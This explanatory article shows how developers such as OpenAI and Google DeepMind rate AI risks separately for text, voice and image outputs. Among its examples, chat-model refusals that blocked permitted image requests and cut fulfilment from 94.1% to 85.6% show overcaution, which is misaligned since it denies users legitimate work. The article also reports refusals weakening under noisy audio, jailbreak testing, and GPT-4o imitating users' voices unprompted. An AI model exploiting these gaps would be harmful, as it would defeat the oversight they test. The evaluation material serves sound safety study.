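# Combining the text, voice and image risk ratings of one AI model into a deployment decision

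## What is being rated when a model gets a risk rating?

An AI risk rating is a developer's judgement of how much serious harm a model could do, or help someone do. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI test their largest models before release, separately for each risk category, such as help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or persuasion (shifting people's opinions). The developer assigns each category a level, such as low, medium or high, and considers these levels when deciding whether to release the model and with what protections.

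Ratings are harder to use when one model produces several kinds of output, such as text, voice and images, because the model may be more dangerous in one form than in another. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), for instance, rates GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium for text and low for voice. The developer still has to make a decision about the model, and how to combine the ratings into that decision depends on what each one measures.

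Developers usually report the ratings in a system card, a document published at a model's release that also covers its safety tests. Google DeepMind prefers the name "model card", and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses both names interchangeably.

### Input and output

A modality is a form of information, such as text, speech, images or video, that a model takes in (an input modality) or produces (an output modality). Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that accepts text, images, audio and video but produces only text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes a model that accepts the same four inputs but produces video with sound. Google DeepMind calls both models multimodal, so the word alone does not show whether a model can produce speech or images.

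The same caution applies to safety tests. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro include "Text to Text Safety" and "Image to Text Safety". The first uses requests that contain only writing and the second uses requests that include a picture, but in both the developer checks a written answer for harm. Compared with the previous model, the scores changed slightly in opposite directions (+0.10% and −0.33%), which is a reason to test both kinds of input. Neither score measures the harm of spoken answers or generated images, because Gemini 3.1 Pro cannot produce them.

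GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a similar case. It takes text and images and produces text, according to the computer-vision company Roboflow. The "Vision" tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give the model forbidden requests that combine text with images and measure the share of its responses that are safe. The card's "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology" test has 322 questions about laboratory work, and is multimodal because some of the questions include a picture. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model has to pick out all the true ones.

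Output deserves separate attention because the victim of a forged photograph or a fake phone call sees or hears only the output, not the prompt. GPT-4o could produce text, audio and images, so it made sense to ask for a modality rating, meaning the rating of one model in one risk category for one output modality. Developers can also split the outputs among different models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's releases, includes separate cards for speech, music and video models. If the ratings of two such models differ, they appear in separate documents about separate products, so nobody has to reconcile them in a single document.

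### Capability, safeguards and residual risk

A "low risk" rating can mean that a model cannot do much harm, that its protections work well, or that little danger remains once the product is in use. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Capability is what the model can do without safeguards. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk a capable model poses, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering out harmful outputs or limiting who gets access. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

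OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, distinguishes between a model's capability, its safeguards and the risk that remains. Testers measure capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since a determined attacker may find a way round refusals. The results go into a Capabilities Report, while a separate Safeguards Report covers how well the protections work and how much risk is left. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows much the same order. It starts with "inherent risk", meaning the risk without protections, then considers mitigation, the residual risk and whether that risk is acceptable.

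GPT-6 Astra's results in biology show how much assessments of a model's capability, safeguards and residual risk can differ. OpenAI treats the model's biological and chemical capability as High. In a test of refusals, which are one safeguard, the model responded safely 99.8% of the time on the most severe group of prompts. OpenAI's leadership then assessed the residual risk and judged the safeguards as a whole sufficient for a public launch. Journalists who each accurately reported a different one of these findings could give readers quite different impressions of the same model.

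A single test score can also mix a model's capability with its safeguards. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. The company's threshold for concern was 80%, the score of a panel of experts. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.33%, but it declined to answer or only partly answered another 16. When OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, the score rose to 90%. The lower score reflects both Astra's capability and its refusals, which are a safeguard. The higher score is an upper bound on capability, since Astra might well have got some of the 16 wrong. OpenAI uses the higher score, which seems right for a test meant to find out what an attacker could extract.

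A reader can compare two modality ratings only if both describe the same thing. If a developer rates a model's text with refusals stripped out, but its speech in the finished app with a filter running, a lower rating for speech may reflect only the filter. The GPT-4o card contains ratings of both kinds. In it, OpenAI describes the residual risk of "unauthorized voice generation", in which the model speaks in a voice the company has not approved, as minimal because a classifier detects such voices and the system cuts off the output. The card's persuasion ratings, however, apply to the model before mitigations. Comparing the "minimal" for voice with the "medium" for text persuasion therefore means comparing a protected product with an unprotected model, and on two different harms.

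### Levels and thresholds

Low, medium, high and critical form an ordinal scale. The labels are ranked, but nobody has established whether the step from low to medium is as large as the step from high to critical. This limits the arithmetic anyone can do with them. Two labels can also differ when the underlying results barely do. For example, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o's text had only "marginally" crossed from low into medium.

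Recent frameworks rely more on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" from its framework because, it said, they had played no operational part. It kept two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, with suitable equipment, carry out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. As far as is publicly known, these definitions are still in force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation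 of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is the "critical capability level". A threshold is useful because it ties a rating to an action, but it doesn't distinguish between models that fall below it. The final column of Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists the critical level as not reached in every risk category. It doesn't show that the model had passed the "alert threshold", a lower early-warning mark, for cyberattacks but not for biological and chemical weapons.

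### The ladder of combination

A published rating summarises hundreds or thousands of separate results. The results for individual test items feed into a result for each test, then for each modality, risk category and model, and finally for the deployment. At each step, someone averages the results, takes the worst one or uses judgement.

A test score is usually an average over the test's items. In the virology test, OpenAI gives credit for a question only if the model selects every true statement and no false one, and the score is the share of questions that earn credit. Astra scored 55.78% before any adjustment for refusals. For some tests of safeguards, OpenAI uses the worst case instead. When it tests jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, it can allow an attacker several attempts and count the defence as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help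 in any of them. A safeguard that holds in 99% of attempts would score 99% as an average, but its probability of holding in all of 100 independent attempts is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

Several tests then have to yield one verdict for a modality. Astra's output is text, and OpenAI ran four tests on it for the High threshold in biology. After the adjustment for refusals, the scores and the company's thresholds were as follows:

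| Test | Astra's score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 63% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 45% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 90% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 63% | 36% |

Three scores are above the line and one is below. OpenAI said that two of the three higher-scoring tests, on hands-on knowledge and unpublished protocols, may have become too easy to be informative. It decided to treat the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than a formula that turns scores into a rating.

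The next step, from modality to risk category, is the one developers least often write down. Astra outputs only text, so it has no ratings to combine. For GPT-4o, OpenAI rated persuasion medium for text, low for voice and medium overall. The card gives an explicit rule for combining category ratings into a rating for the model, but none for combining the two modality ratings into a category rating. Such rules may be rare partly because so many leading models produce only text and don't need one. Tables of severe risks therefore tend to have a row for each category and no column for modality, as in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise organizes its chapters by risk category.

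In 2024, OpenAI gave each model the overall risk rating of its highest-rated category, so GPT-4o was rated medium risk only because of its persuasion rating. More recently, the company has reported the category ratings side by side. It rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

The last step, deciding on deployment, is a judgement about a particular product and its users. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind considers how well the mitigations work, how wide the release is, what other public models can already do, and how frequent and severe past incidents were. The same model can therefore have different residual risks in two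 products, even though its capabilities are the same in both.

### What one overall rating leaves out

Imagine a model that can write, speak and make pictures. Its developer rates it in two categories and runs out of time before testing everything.

| | Text | Speech | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | low | medium | not tested |
| Biological weapons | low | not tested | not tested |

Under the highest-rating rule, the developer publishes one word, "medium". A reader cannot tell from that word that the rating comes entirely from spoken persuasion, or that half of the grid is empty. If each cell may be low, medium or untested, 3<sup>6</sup> − 2<sup>6</sup> = 665 grids produce an overall medium. They range from a grid with a medium in all six cells to one with a medium in a single cell and the other five untested.

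The empty cells are the more serious omission. The developer took the highest of three results as the overall rating, so further tests could raise it but never lower it. If someone had tested the model's images for persuasion and found high risk, the whole model would be rated high. By publishing "medium", the developer in effect assumes, without evidence, that every untested cell is medium or lower.

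The grid can also be misleading if its ratings measure different things. Suppose the developer tested text on a version of the model without refusals, but tested speech in the finished app with its filters on. The medium rating for speech then describes the risk that remains after filtering, and the model's underlying capability may be higher. A second grid listing the kind of rating in each cell would show the difference.

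Real grids have such gaps. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o for severe risks in 2024, it examined the model's text in all four of its risk categories but its audio only in persuasion.

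## What happened when GPT-4o's text and voice were rated separately?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the predecessor of the 2025 rulebook, was in force when GPT-4o came out. Under it, the company rated its most advanced models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy (the ability to gather resources, copy itself or do AI research without human help). OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk medium for text and low for voice, based on two separate studies.

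### Two studies of persuasion

For text, OpenAI had GPT-4o write articles and hold chatbot conversations on political topics, then compared their effect on people's opinions with that of articles by professional writers. The AI was not more persuasive in aggregate, but it did better than the human version in three of twelve instances.

OpenAI did not define an "instance", but it is probably one combination of topic, political side and AI format. The chart in the web version of the card covers three topics (abortion, the minimum wage and immigration), with liberal and conservative results for each. With two AI formats, that makes twelve combinations.

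It is also unclear what "exceeded" means, which affects how to interpret the three wins. If it means only that the AI's average was higher, a model exactly as persuasive as the human writers would win about six of the twelve comparisons. It would win three or more about 98% of the time if the comparisons were independent, so three wins would be a poor result. But if OpenAI counted only statistically significant wins, with a 5% chance of a false win in each comparison, luck alone would produce three or more only about 2% of the time. The three wins would then be real evidence that GPT-4o could beat professionals on some subjects.

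OpenAI changed the method for voice. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races, presumably to avoid influencing a close one. Participants either listened to a recorded clip or held a conversation of several turns, with GPT-4o or a human doing the talking. The outcome was a hypothetical party preference, which OpenAI measured straight away and again a week later. OpenAI gives these effect sizes in the web version:

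| | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Human conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| AI audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Human audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |

The AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations (5.74 ÷ 8.85), and the AI clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips (6.08 ÷ 7.82). OpenAI concluded that the voice model was not more persuasive than a human in either format.

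A week later, most of the effect had gone for both AI and human speakers. About a fifth of the initial effect remained for human conversations and about a seventh for AI conversations. The effect of the AI clips was slightly below zero, though this may just be noise. OpenAI played participants clips arguing the opposite side to undo any lasting influence, but only after the follow-up survey, so this cannot explain the fading. AI persuasion does not always fade this fast. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of text conversations, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month.

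### The results against the definitions

In the 2023 framework, a model's persuasion risk is low if its content is about as persuasive as a low-quality article. It is medium if the content is as persuasive as typical human-written material. OpenAI's examples are an op-ed from a reputable news source and a one-to-one conversation with a randomly chosen person. The risk is high if the model matches a "country-wide change agent", and critical if it can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The main worry at medium is that a model can produce, at almost no cost, strong persuasion that normally takes a lot of human work. OpenAI compared this to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

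By these definitions, a model only has to be comparable to humans in persuasiveness to be rated medium. OpenAI's summary of both studies, "not more persuasive than a human", therefore fits a medium rating as well as a low one.

The text rating is fairly easy to defend. The definition requires only a comparison with typical human writing, and GPT-4o sometimes beat professional articles, which are a harder standard.

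Voice is harder to classify. The second example of medium is a conversation with a random person, and GPT-4o's spoken conversations had about two thirds of the effect of a human's. Whether that is "comparable" depends on the threshold. OpenAI used "pre-registered thresholds", which is good practice because it stops a company from changing them after seeing the results. But the card does not give the thresholds, so an outsider can't check how close voice came to medium. Neither study included a low-quality article, which is the standard for low, so the voice model may have been far more persuasive than such an article and still have fallen short of OpenAI's threshold for medium.

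The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz anticipated this problem in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, written in December 2023. He called the persuasion levels far too vague and asked how many people a model would have to persuade, of what, and under what conditions. He wanted a numerical score, such as "a 2.6 on the persuasion scale". He also warned against assuming that text was a good guide to what a model could do with voice or images. OpenAI did test GPT-4o's voice, which scored lower than its text.

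### Voice, or the study of voice?

The text and voice studies differed in much more than modality, so the lower rating for voice can't establish that GPT-4o was less persuasive when it spoke than when it wrote.

| | Text study | Voice study |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | opinions on political topics | hypothetical party preference |
| AI formats | articles, chatbots | audio clips, conversations |
| Human comparison | professional articles | clips and conversations, each in the matching format |
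| Reported result | an aggregate, and 3 wins in 12 | two ratios |
| Follow-up in the card | none | after one week |

The different human comparisons do not seem to be enough to explain the split between GPT-4o's text and voice results. The text study compared a chatbot with an article, and conversation seems to be the more persuasive format. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in a text conversation than in a static 200-word message. GPT-4o's voice had no such advantage, because OpenAI compared its conversations with human conversations, which had the largest effect in the voice study. By a rough calculation from the published figures, comparing the AI's spoken conversations with the human clips instead would have raised the AI's effect only from 65% to 73% of the human effect (5.74 ÷ 7.82), so the voice model would still have been less persuasive.

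The choice of outcome could matter more. People may be less willing to change their party than their view on the minimum wage, which would shrink every effect in the voice study. Dividing by the human effect should correct for some of this, since the human speakers faced the same difficulty. It would correct for all of it only if the harder task reduced the human and AI effects by the same proportion, which nobody tested.

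The number of comparisons is, to my mind, the more serious difficulty.

In aggregate, neither text nor voice was rated more persuasive than humans. Text differed in that the AI won three of twelve comparisons, but OpenAI reported only two comparisons for voice. If each comparison has a 10% chance of favouring the AI by luck, the chance of at least one such win is 72% with twelve comparisons and 19% with two. If OpenAI had broken the voice results down by topic and political side, the AI might have won a few of those comparisons too.

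Some evidence also suggests that the gap could be real. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and several AI models, including ChatGPT-4o. In the first, the AI shifted people's views on UK policies by 8.2 percentage points more than members of the public did, and by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. Much of the advantage seems to come from writing more. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

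Speech has a similar limit. At about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say, and few people would sit through several of those. A model that persuades by giving many facts could well be less persuasive when it speaks. But Hackenburg and colleagues, like most researchers on AI persuasion, tested only text, so this is still a guess.

Their results also suggest that the 2024 ones are out of date. An AI that is clearly more persuasive than a random member of the public in a one-to-one text conversation exceeds the framework's example of medium risk. GPT-4o's "marginally" medium rating is best read as a finding about one model, tested with the prompts and methods of 2024. OpenAI's current models have no persuasion rating to compare with it, because the company removed persuasion from the framework in 2025.

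### The cells OpenAI left empty

Laid out by modality, the severe-risk ratings in the card look like this:

| | Text | Voice | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low | not rated | not rated |
| Biological threats | low | not rated | not rated |
| Persuasion | medium | low | not rated |
| Autonomy | low | not rated | not rated |

Five of the twelve cells have a rating. Yet OpenAI wrote at the top of the web version that the "voice modality doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks". It had data to support this for political persuasion, but for the other three categories it relied on the assumption that a model is no more dangerous speaking than writing.

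The assumption is reasonable for cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's hacking ability on 172 competition tasks, letting it use software tools over as many as 30 rounds. It solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. An attacker gains little from hearing computer code read aloud. The assumption is less certain for biology, because a voice assistant could talk someone through a laboratory procedure while their hands were busy. OpenAI found that GPT-4o mostly refused the same requests in audio as in text, but that isn't evidence about its capability.

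Even the low rating for voice persuasion covers only part of what the 2023 framework counts as persuasion. The framework includes deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), and its sample scorecard has tests of whether a model can write a convincing phishing email, raise donations or talk employees into running unsafe code. The persuasion section of the GPT-4o card reports only the political studies. The low rating is therefore not based on any test of phone scams, which are probably the first misuse most people would think of for a humanlike synthetic voice. OpenAI dealt with impersonation separately, by limiting the model to preset voices.

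### A rule for categories but not for modalities

Under the highest-rating rule for categories in the 2023 framework, OpenAI's commitments apply when any one category becomes more severe, "rather than only when they all increase together". OpenAI reasoned that abilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate, so acting on any single rise errs on the side of safety. It also said that keeping the categories separate lets specialists design the tests for their own field and lets the company aim safeguards at one danger without resorting to broader, more disruptive measures. Mowshowitz, who criticised much else in the framework, welcomed the highest-rating rule.

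The argument about uneven progress applies equally to modalities, since a developer might greatly improve a model's speech in a year when its writing barely changes. But neither the framework nor the card has a rule for combining modality ratings within a category. The sample scorecard has a row for each category and columns for the risk before and after mitigation, with no place to enter text and voice separately.

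Read literally, the definitions of the levels give the category the rating of the model's most persuasive modality. A model is medium if it "can create" content as persuasive as typical human writing, so a model that can do this in text is medium even if its voice is less persuasive. OpenAI's commitment to test for the "worst known case" supports the same reading, although the company was referring to specially trained versions of a model, not different outputs.

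OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o is consistent with this, but a single case can't show which rule it followed. The scorecard in OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), dated 8 May, listed persuasion as medium both before and after mitigation. At that launch, the company released only text output and held back the new audio. In August, the card added a low rating for voice, and the medium rating didn't change. It would have stayed the same if OpenAI used the highest rating, if it let text alone decide the category, or if nobody saw a reason to reopen the May scorecard.

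How the two ratings were combined made no practical difference in 2024. GPT-4o's text was rated medium and its voice low. OpenAI could deploy any model rated medium or below after mitigation, and its extra security requirements began at high, so any rule that returned low, medium or something in between would have led to the same decision.

The single rating made the card easier to misread. McKay, in *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*, reported that the model's potential for persuasion, "particularly in audio", was a borderline medium risk, but that rating came from text, not audio.

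### If voice had been high and text low

Suppose OpenAI had tested a model under the same framework and rated its persuasion risk high in voice and low in text. The scorecard has one space for persuasion risk before mitigation, and OpenAI never wrote down a rule for combining the two ratings. Under the highest-rating rule, the entry would be high, and OpenAI couldn't deploy the model as it stood. If the text rating decided, the entry would be low. Numbering the levels from one to four and averaging them would give (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, or medium. Under either of the last two rules, OpenAI could release the model with its voice switched on and no further safeguards.

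Suppose it enters high. The framework includes a worked example of a high persuasion rating, which makes the next steps fairly clear. The Preparedness team, which runs the tests, presents its evidence, and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts it. OpenAI must then hold back deployment until mitigations bring the risk down to medium or lower. It must also protect the model against theft, in this example probably by foreign disinformation groups. The advisory group agrees on a plan, the company's leadership approves it, and the board can overrule them. Testing continues throughout development, and an outside auditor checks the results before release. OpenAI may keep developing the model in the meantime, because the limit on further development applies only at critical.

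The obvious mitigation is to switch off speech and release only the text version, which is rated low. The framework doesn't mention this option, but it lists restricting deployment to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, and removing the dangerous output seems at least as effective. Training the voice to refuse political requests would be less effective, because a model that refuses to discuss politics can still persuade people of many other things. Mowshowitz raised this objection to the framework's sample scorecard, in which mitigations lower political persuasion from medium to low. GPT-4o's preset voices and voice-matching classifier wouldn't help, because they prevent impersonation but don't make the model's arguments less convincing. Whichever mitigation it chose, OpenAI would have to repeat its persuasion tests on the mitigated model, again looking for the worst case.

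Switching off speech would let OpenAI deploy the model but would not reduce the security it needs. The ability to speak would still be in the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone who stole them could turn it back on. The rating before mitigation would stay at high, and OpenAI would have to guard the model accordingly, even if customers could use only a text chatbot with a low rating.

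## Do safeguards trained on text carry over to speech, images and video?

A model's ratings can differ between modalities because its safeguards work better in some than in others. Developers do much of their safety training on text, then rely on the model to refuse the same requests in speech or images. Refusal transfer is the extent to which refusals learned in one modality hold in another. It matters most for ratings of residual risk, and probably doesn't explain the difference between GPT-4o's persuasion ratings, which apply to the model before mitigations.

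### Why a refusal may not transfer

A model receives text as words or parts of words, called tokens, a recording as a series of very short sounds, and a picture as a grid of small patches, all converted into numbers. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which the model maps every kind of input into one shared internal space. A spoken sentence should then end up close to its written version. If the two are close enough, a model that has learned to refuse the written request will also refuse the spoken one. If background noise or an odd tone of voice moves the spoken request to an unfamiliar part of that space, the model may answer it. This account is plausible, but developers mostly measure how often refusals transfer rather than study why they do.

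Whether safeguards carry over also depends on how the product is built. Many voice assistants chain together three programs. One transcribes the user's speech, a text model writes an answer, and a third program reads it aloud. The text model receives only the transcript, without the speaker's tone or accent, so its refusals carry over unless the transcription is wrong. GPT-4o, by contrast, handles text, audio and images in a single network, so OpenAI had to test whether its refusals carried over.

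### Requests whose danger is in the words

OpenAI reused its text safety tests to check whether GPT-4o's safeguards carry over to speech. A speech synthesiser read the requests aloud, GPT-4o replied in speech, and an automatic grader checked a transcript of the reply. The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. It accepted about the same share of harmless requests in both (81% in text and 82% in audio), so it didn't stay safe in audio just by refusing more.

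Unsafe answers rose from 5% for text to 7% for audio, an increase of two fifths. But a second set of results, in the card's appendix, slightly favours audio, with scores of 99% for text and 100% for audio. On requests about non-violent crime, text scored 97% and audio 100%. OpenAI also tried 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found no difference in the model's safety behaviour.

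These are good results for clean, synthetic speech. OpenAI acknowledged that its method might not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over each other, and it left out or rewrote requests that are awkward to read aloud, such as equations and code. Outside these tests, its staff and testers saw refusals weaken when the audio was poor, noisy or echoing, and when someone interrupted the model, though the company called this evidence anecdotal and gave no rates. The 93% may therefore be too high for someone calling from a busy street.

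Few later figures allow the same comparison. Google DeepMind's scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, show only changes from the previous model, so readers can't tell from them whether the model gives more unsafe answers to images than to text.

### Dangers that a transcript leaves out

Filters are a second layer of protection, and they also often start from text. For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its existing text filter over transcripts of what the user and the model said, and blocked the output if the filter found certain severe kinds of content. This is an easy way to extend a text safeguard to speech, and it makes sense for content such as spoken instructions for a crime, which are just as recognisable in a transcript.

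A transcript doesn't show whose voice is speaking. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked, and the transcript of such a reply could look normal. OpenAI therefore used a classifier that checked the audio itself for departures from the approved voice. In internal tests, it caught every meaningful departure, and about 95% of its alarms were correct.

Some requests also make sense only in audio. A user can play a recording and ask who is speaking, or how intelligent the speaker is. Ordinary text training gives a model little practice with such questions, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o specifically to handle them:

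| | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Answers when identification is allowed | 70% | 83% |
| Responds properly to questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

"Allowed" here includes naming the source of a famous quotation. The early version may also have lacked some of the general safety training, so some of the improvement may have come from adding that training rather than from fixing what text training missed. Even so, the model initially scored well below its 93% on ordinary requests in audio, and after extra training it still mishandled about one in six questions about traits.

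Music caused a similar problem, because a transcript can contain a song's lyrics but not its tune. OpenAI adapted some text filters to catch copyrighted material in conversations, but it also built filters to detect music in the output. In the first limited release of the voice product, it told the model not to sing at all.

### Longer and more ambiguous conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two newer voice models released in July 2026, GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, which can listen and speak at the same time. For their safety training, OpenAI used the same infrastructure as for its flagship models. One safety test used audio from users who had agreed to share it, and the other used artificial requests written to cover difficult parts of the company's rules and then turned into speech. The table gives the share of safe responses from GPT-Live-1 and from its predecessor,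 the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode.

| | Advanced Voice, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | Advanced Voice, artificial prompts | GPT-Live-1, artificial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 74% | 97% | 63% | 97% |
| Self-harm | 89% | 96% | 72% | 98% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 97% | 76% | 97% |
| Personal data | 96% | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| Mental health | 90% | 90% | 57% | 84% |
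| Emotional reliance | 88% | 82% | 72% | 91% |

In the artificial test, the score for hate also rose from 87% to 100%, and the score for gore rose from 61% to 97%. GPT-Live-1's four lowest scores are all for mental health and emotional reliance (a user's growing dependence on the model). Its other ten scores are 96% or higher.

A request for help with a crime is usually recognisable from a sentence or two, but emotional reliance can build up over a long conversation in which no single reply is clearly wrong, so a model has less to refuse. OpenAI takes the high scores on artificial prompts as a sign that safety training is transferring for "clear, intentionally constructed risks". It warns that this may not hold in real use, because real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep trying to steer the model towards unsafe answers. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1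 scored lower with real prompts than with artificial ones (82% against 91%), but on mental health it scored higher with real prompts.

The table can't show that speech is the cause, because it compares voice models only with other voice models. GPT-Live-1 may be no worse on mental health than a text model would be. The improvement over Advanced Voice is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI built the real-prompt test around cases that Advanced Voice had handled badly, and almost any new model would look better on such a test. OpenAI also says it transcribed the users' recordings before generating the model's responses, so the model may have received some of these prompts as text instead of audio.

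OpenAI says the fall in emotional reliance from 88% to 82% was not statistically significant. These voice models are no longer the newest, since *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its safety documents, lists a separate card for GPT-Live-1.1.

Testers also examined GPT-Live without its filters, starting with a version that had no safety training. That version already followed the rules on voice cloning and impersonation, but sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm became priorities for further work. GPT-4o had needed a special safeguard against imitating voices, so different voice models may have different weak points.

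### Borrowing the safeguards of a text model

GPT-Live can pass harder questions to one of OpenAI's text models. OpenAI says the resulting work reflects the safety training of the model that did it. This is a little like the older chain of programs, except that GPT-Live still receives the user's speech and selects what to pass on. Refusals no longer have to transfer to speech for the work that the text model does.

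A voice model that hands work to a text model also gains access to that model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that neither GPT-Live model, working alone, could plausibly count as High in any severe-risk category. But in ChatGPT they can hand work to a text model that is much more capable in biology, so OpenAI relies on that model's safeguards and on monitors that can end the call. The voice models pose limited cyber risk on their own because they cannot run code and have few tools.

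OpenAI tested GPT-Live with the handovers it uses in its own product. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* says developers can connect the voice model to GPT-6 Astra or to another company's model. If they connect one with weaker refusals, OpenAI's scores may overstate how safe the resulting voice assistant is.

The filters for GPT-Live work during the conversation. When they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken warning or end the conversation. A listener may still hear the beginning of a harmful answer before the system intervenes. An image generator can avoid this problem by checking the finished picture before anyone sees it.

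### Pictures

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, shows how much a model's own training can matter. The image generator has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons and can use tools such as web search before generating an image. OpenAI gave both modes requests designed to produce images that break its rules, then counted the violating images and checked how many its filters would have caught.

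| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Violations caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by at least one filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed violations, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Thinking mode produced violating pictures less than a third as often as the other mode. OpenAI attributes this to "safe completions", a training method it introduced for GPT-5 that teaches a model to give a safe version of what the user wants. Thinking mode can change a forbidden request into an acceptable one before drawing. This suggests that safety training transfers better to pictures when the model can reason about the request first. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two modes also differ in their tools.

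The final rates of missed violations are almost the same, though, because the filters did worse in thinking mode. The model had probably already dealt with the most obvious requests, leaving the filters with harder ones. If the filters had caught 96.1% of violations in thinking mode too, missed violations would have made up about 0.3% of all its pictures instead of 0.8%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's refusals and filters will be as effective together as they were when tested separately.

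A safeguard that checks only the request can miss violating pictures, because a prompt can look harmless and still lead to a picture that breaks the rules. The prompt filter would have missed 23% of the violating pictures in instant mode and 52% in thinking mode. The image filter, which checks the picture itself, did better in both modes, but each filter caught some pictures that the other missed.

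A chat model can also refuse acceptable requests for pictures. OpenAI found this when it added image generation to GPT-4o in 2025. With filters alone, the system avoided output that broke the rules in 95.5% of difficult tests. Adding the chat model's refusals raised this to 97.1%, but the system then fulfilled only 85.6% of acceptable requests, down from 94.1%. The refusals prevented about a third of the remaining violations but more than doubled the number of wrongly refused requests.

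By September 2026 the results had changed little. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, in difficult tests, the new version Sunburst would have shown the user a picture that violated policy 1.09% of the time and the other new version, Flare, 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. Images 2.0 had scored 0.9% in April, so rates from different cards do not show a reliable trend.

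When OpenAI tested Sunburst with prompts meant to produce sexual pictures, the filters blocked 89.1% and only 10.4% led to a safe picture. With prompts about hate, the filters blocked 11.9% and 87.7% led to a safe picture. A violating picture would have reached the user for a similar share of prompts, 0.52% for sexual content and 0.36% for hate. A single residual-risk rating would not show that users could see far more violating sexual pictures than hateful ones if the filters failed.

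All these rates come from requests designed to cause trouble, so they don't measure how often ordinary users see violating pictures. Small rates can still matter, because people now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products (OpenAI, *Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). If one request in ten thousand were as difficult as those in the tests, and 1% of these produced a violating picture, there would be about 4,000 such pictures a week.

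### Dangerous knowledge in a picture

A picture can also contain instructions. For Images 2.0, OpenAI tried to produce infographics and similar pictures that would help a novice make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to assess them. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged the pictures accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI therefore protected the model as if its biological capability were High. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and a monitor applied this policy to all of the generator's inputs and outputs.

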